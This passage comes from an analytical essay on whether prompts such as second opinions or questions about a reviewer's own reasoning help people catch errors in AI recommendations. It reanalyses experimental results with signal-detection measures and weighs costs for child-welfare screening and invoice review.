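However, these workers rushed. Each review was at least 280 words long, and the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading all 20 reviews in that time would mean reading more than 1,900 words a minute, which hardly anybody can do, so they must have skimmed. A person who has only skimmed a review can't judge a disagreement about it. Workers could also have earned the accuracy bonus by accepting every answer from the AI, which would have given them a score of 75 percent. The result probably applies better to overloaded reviewers than to ones who read the file.

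In the third experiment, 336 people had to click a button if they wanted a second opinion, and only about a third ever did. Among the people offered opinions that usually agreed with the AI, those who clicked were hardly better than chance at knowing when they needed help. They asked for a second opinion on 51 percent of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right.

Yet the study's best evidence for a gain in sensitivity comes from these 31 people. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone who had no button but was similar in age, education and other characteristics.

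| | No second opinion | Asked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 61% | 47% |
| **Right answers rejected (calculated)** | 21% | 20% |
| **Accuracy** | 69% | 73% |
| **Approximate d′** | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The second row follows from the other figures, because the AI was right on three quarters of the reviews. If that row is accurate, people corrected more errors without wrongly overriding the AI any more often, which is what an advocate would hope for from a good prompt.

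Offering second opinions on request may be better than showing them every time, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The comparison that favours it leaves out most of the people who had the option. The analysis was also exploratory, the gain in accuracy could be chance, and people who click a button to ask for a second opinion may be more attentive than others of the same age and education. When the second opinions came from people who usually disagreed with the AI, those who asked for them also rejected more right answers. Among everyone who had the button, including those who never used it, people rejected significantly more of the AI's right answers and did not accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones.

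### Questions about the reviewer's own reasoning

Defenders of prompts can reply that most of them direct people's attention to the wrong thing. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) argue that earlier methods make people think about the AI's output, though the flaw is often in the person's own reasoning. They propose having the software examine that reasoning instead.

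They tested it on house prices. A participant first predicts whether a house sold for a low, medium or high price, and selects the facts that support the prediction. Suppose she answers "high" because the house has a large living area and two fireplaces. The software uses a model based on past sales to calculate how confident the model would be in her answer given only those two facts. It then recalculates with facts added or removed. If the quality of the kitchen would lower the model's confidence, the software asks her how considering the kitchen would change her own confidence. The software waits for her answer before showing the model's estimate and how often similar houses in the data sold for a high price. It can also ask her to drop a misleading fact, or to consider another answer that some of the facts support.

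In the experiment, 402 online workers in the United States each made ten predictions, and the AI was right on eight. Some were assigned to see the AI's prediction, confidence and reasons in the usual way, and others to answer the questions about their reasoning.

| | Ordinary recommendation | Questions about own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Differed from the AI when it was wrong** | 33% | 46% |
| **Differed from the AI when it was right** | 20% | 28% |
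| **Approximate d′** | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| **Approximate criterion** | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Most of the change is in the criterion, and the gain in d′ is too small to mean much. In 100 predictions, the questions would lead people away from at most three wrong answers and about six right ones. Accuracy did not differ reliably between these two groups.

Even the change in the criterion is hard to interpret, because the people who answered questions never saw the AI's prediction. They could agree with it only by arriving at the same answer on their own. Some of the difference might have appeared even if the software had hidden its prediction and asked no questions. The natural comparison is with the people who worked without any AI, but Tian and colleagues don't report how often their answers matched the AI's predictions.

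Participants also found the questions more demanding, rating the mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary recommendation. The people who followed fewer wrong predictions were mainly those who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. It is plausible that people need some knowledge of a subject before questions about their reasoning can help. But the researchers divided participants by five traits, and with that many comparisons some differences are likely to appear by chance. The proposal is sensible, but there is not yet much evidence that it improves people's judgement.

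### When more objections are worth having

Another reply grants that prompts mostly produce more objections, and holds that objections are what some agencies need. Counting errors gives a missed danger to a child the same weight as a needless visit. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, ΔC the rise in the catch rate and ΔW the rise in the wrongful-override rate. If a missed error does w times as much harm as a wrongful override, a prompt reduces total harm when

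w × e × ΔC > (1 − e) × ΔW

The table applies this to the prompts above. Its last column assumes that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, as in the invented caseload.

| | ΔC (points) | ΔW (points) | Reduces errors if the share wrong is above | Reduces harm at 10% wrong if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented prompt, d′ rises** | 15 | 2 | 12% | 1.2 |
| **Invented prompt, d′ unchanged** | 15 | 5.3 | 26% | 3.2 |
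| **Second opinion on every case (Lu and colleagues)** | 12 | 6.1 | 34% | 4.6 |
| **Questions about own reasoning (Tian and colleagues)** | 13 | 7.9 | 38% | 5.6 |

A county could easily decide that missing a child in danger is more than six times as bad as a needless visit. Every prompt in the table would then be worth using, ignoring the time it takes. For a firm that checks invoices, where undoing a wrongful override may cost about as much as missing an error, only the first prompt comes close to being worth using.

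This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but accepting it means giving up much of the advocates' original claim that prompts help people recognise errors. If a prompt only makes workers readier to object, a county that wants more investigations could get them without a list of questions. It could tell workers to investigate on less evidence, or lower the cut-off for the mandatory label from 18 to 17.

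Moving the cut-off is not quite a substitute, because it affects only cases near the line. A family with a displayed score of 4 and a correct score of 19 would still have no label, but a worker who needs less doubt to object might investigate. A county could also limit the prompt to calls workers are about to close on the software's advice. The extra corrections would then protect children, and the extra wrongful overrides would lead to needless visits. A prompt on every call would also lead workers to close some calls they should have investigated, which is the mistake the county most wants to avoid.

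### Hurry and habit

Reviewers in a working office have less time than most participants in experiments, and they see the same prompt every day. Research on time pressure is somewhat reassuring, since the residents whom Norman and colleagues told to hurry did as well as the others. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, gave one group 15 minutes for a set of written cases and another 30. The groups made about the same number of errors, and a checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference. But the time pressure was mild. The group with 15 minutes took 52 seconds per case and the group with 30 took 68, so even people with twice the time used little of the extra time.

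Records of how long people take can't show whether more time would help. The radiologists in the mammography study were more accurate on the cases they spent longer on, but the medical residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* were faster on the cases they got right. Only an experiment that changes how long people take can show whether more time helps, and experiments with doctors have mostly found no effect.

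Prompts to think again take time. If each of Allegheny County's 15,000 calls a year took ten minutes to screen, a prompt that slowed workers by 30 percent would add 750 hours of work a year. Without more staff, those hours would come out of the time for other calls. A worker who has to answer questions about a call that looks safe may have less time to open the records on the next one, and an experiment without time limits won't detect the resulting errors.

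Much less is known about habituation, the weakening of a response as people get used to its trigger. Lu's film reviews took most people about three minutes, the mammograms about 20 and the house prices about 25. The agent study and the medical students' cases took up to an hour. These sessions were too short to show how a reviewer responds to the same question for the five-hundredth time. By then, she may have learned which answer lets her continue, just as people learn to click through a cookie notice.

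The experiments contain a few hints that people may put less effort into prompts as they get used to them. Lu and colleagues suggest that second opinions on every case could become a shortcut that saves people from thinking. One participant who checked the agent's work expected to look at only some of the requirements in everyday use, but still liked having the list. If habituation mainly reduces the effort people put into a prompt, the benefit will fade while the delay remains. Repeated questions might also teach people what to look for, so that they eventually check without a reminder. Tian and colleagues tested for a similar effect by having participants make five more predictions without help. They found no significant effect on learning, though ten house prices gave participants little to learn from.
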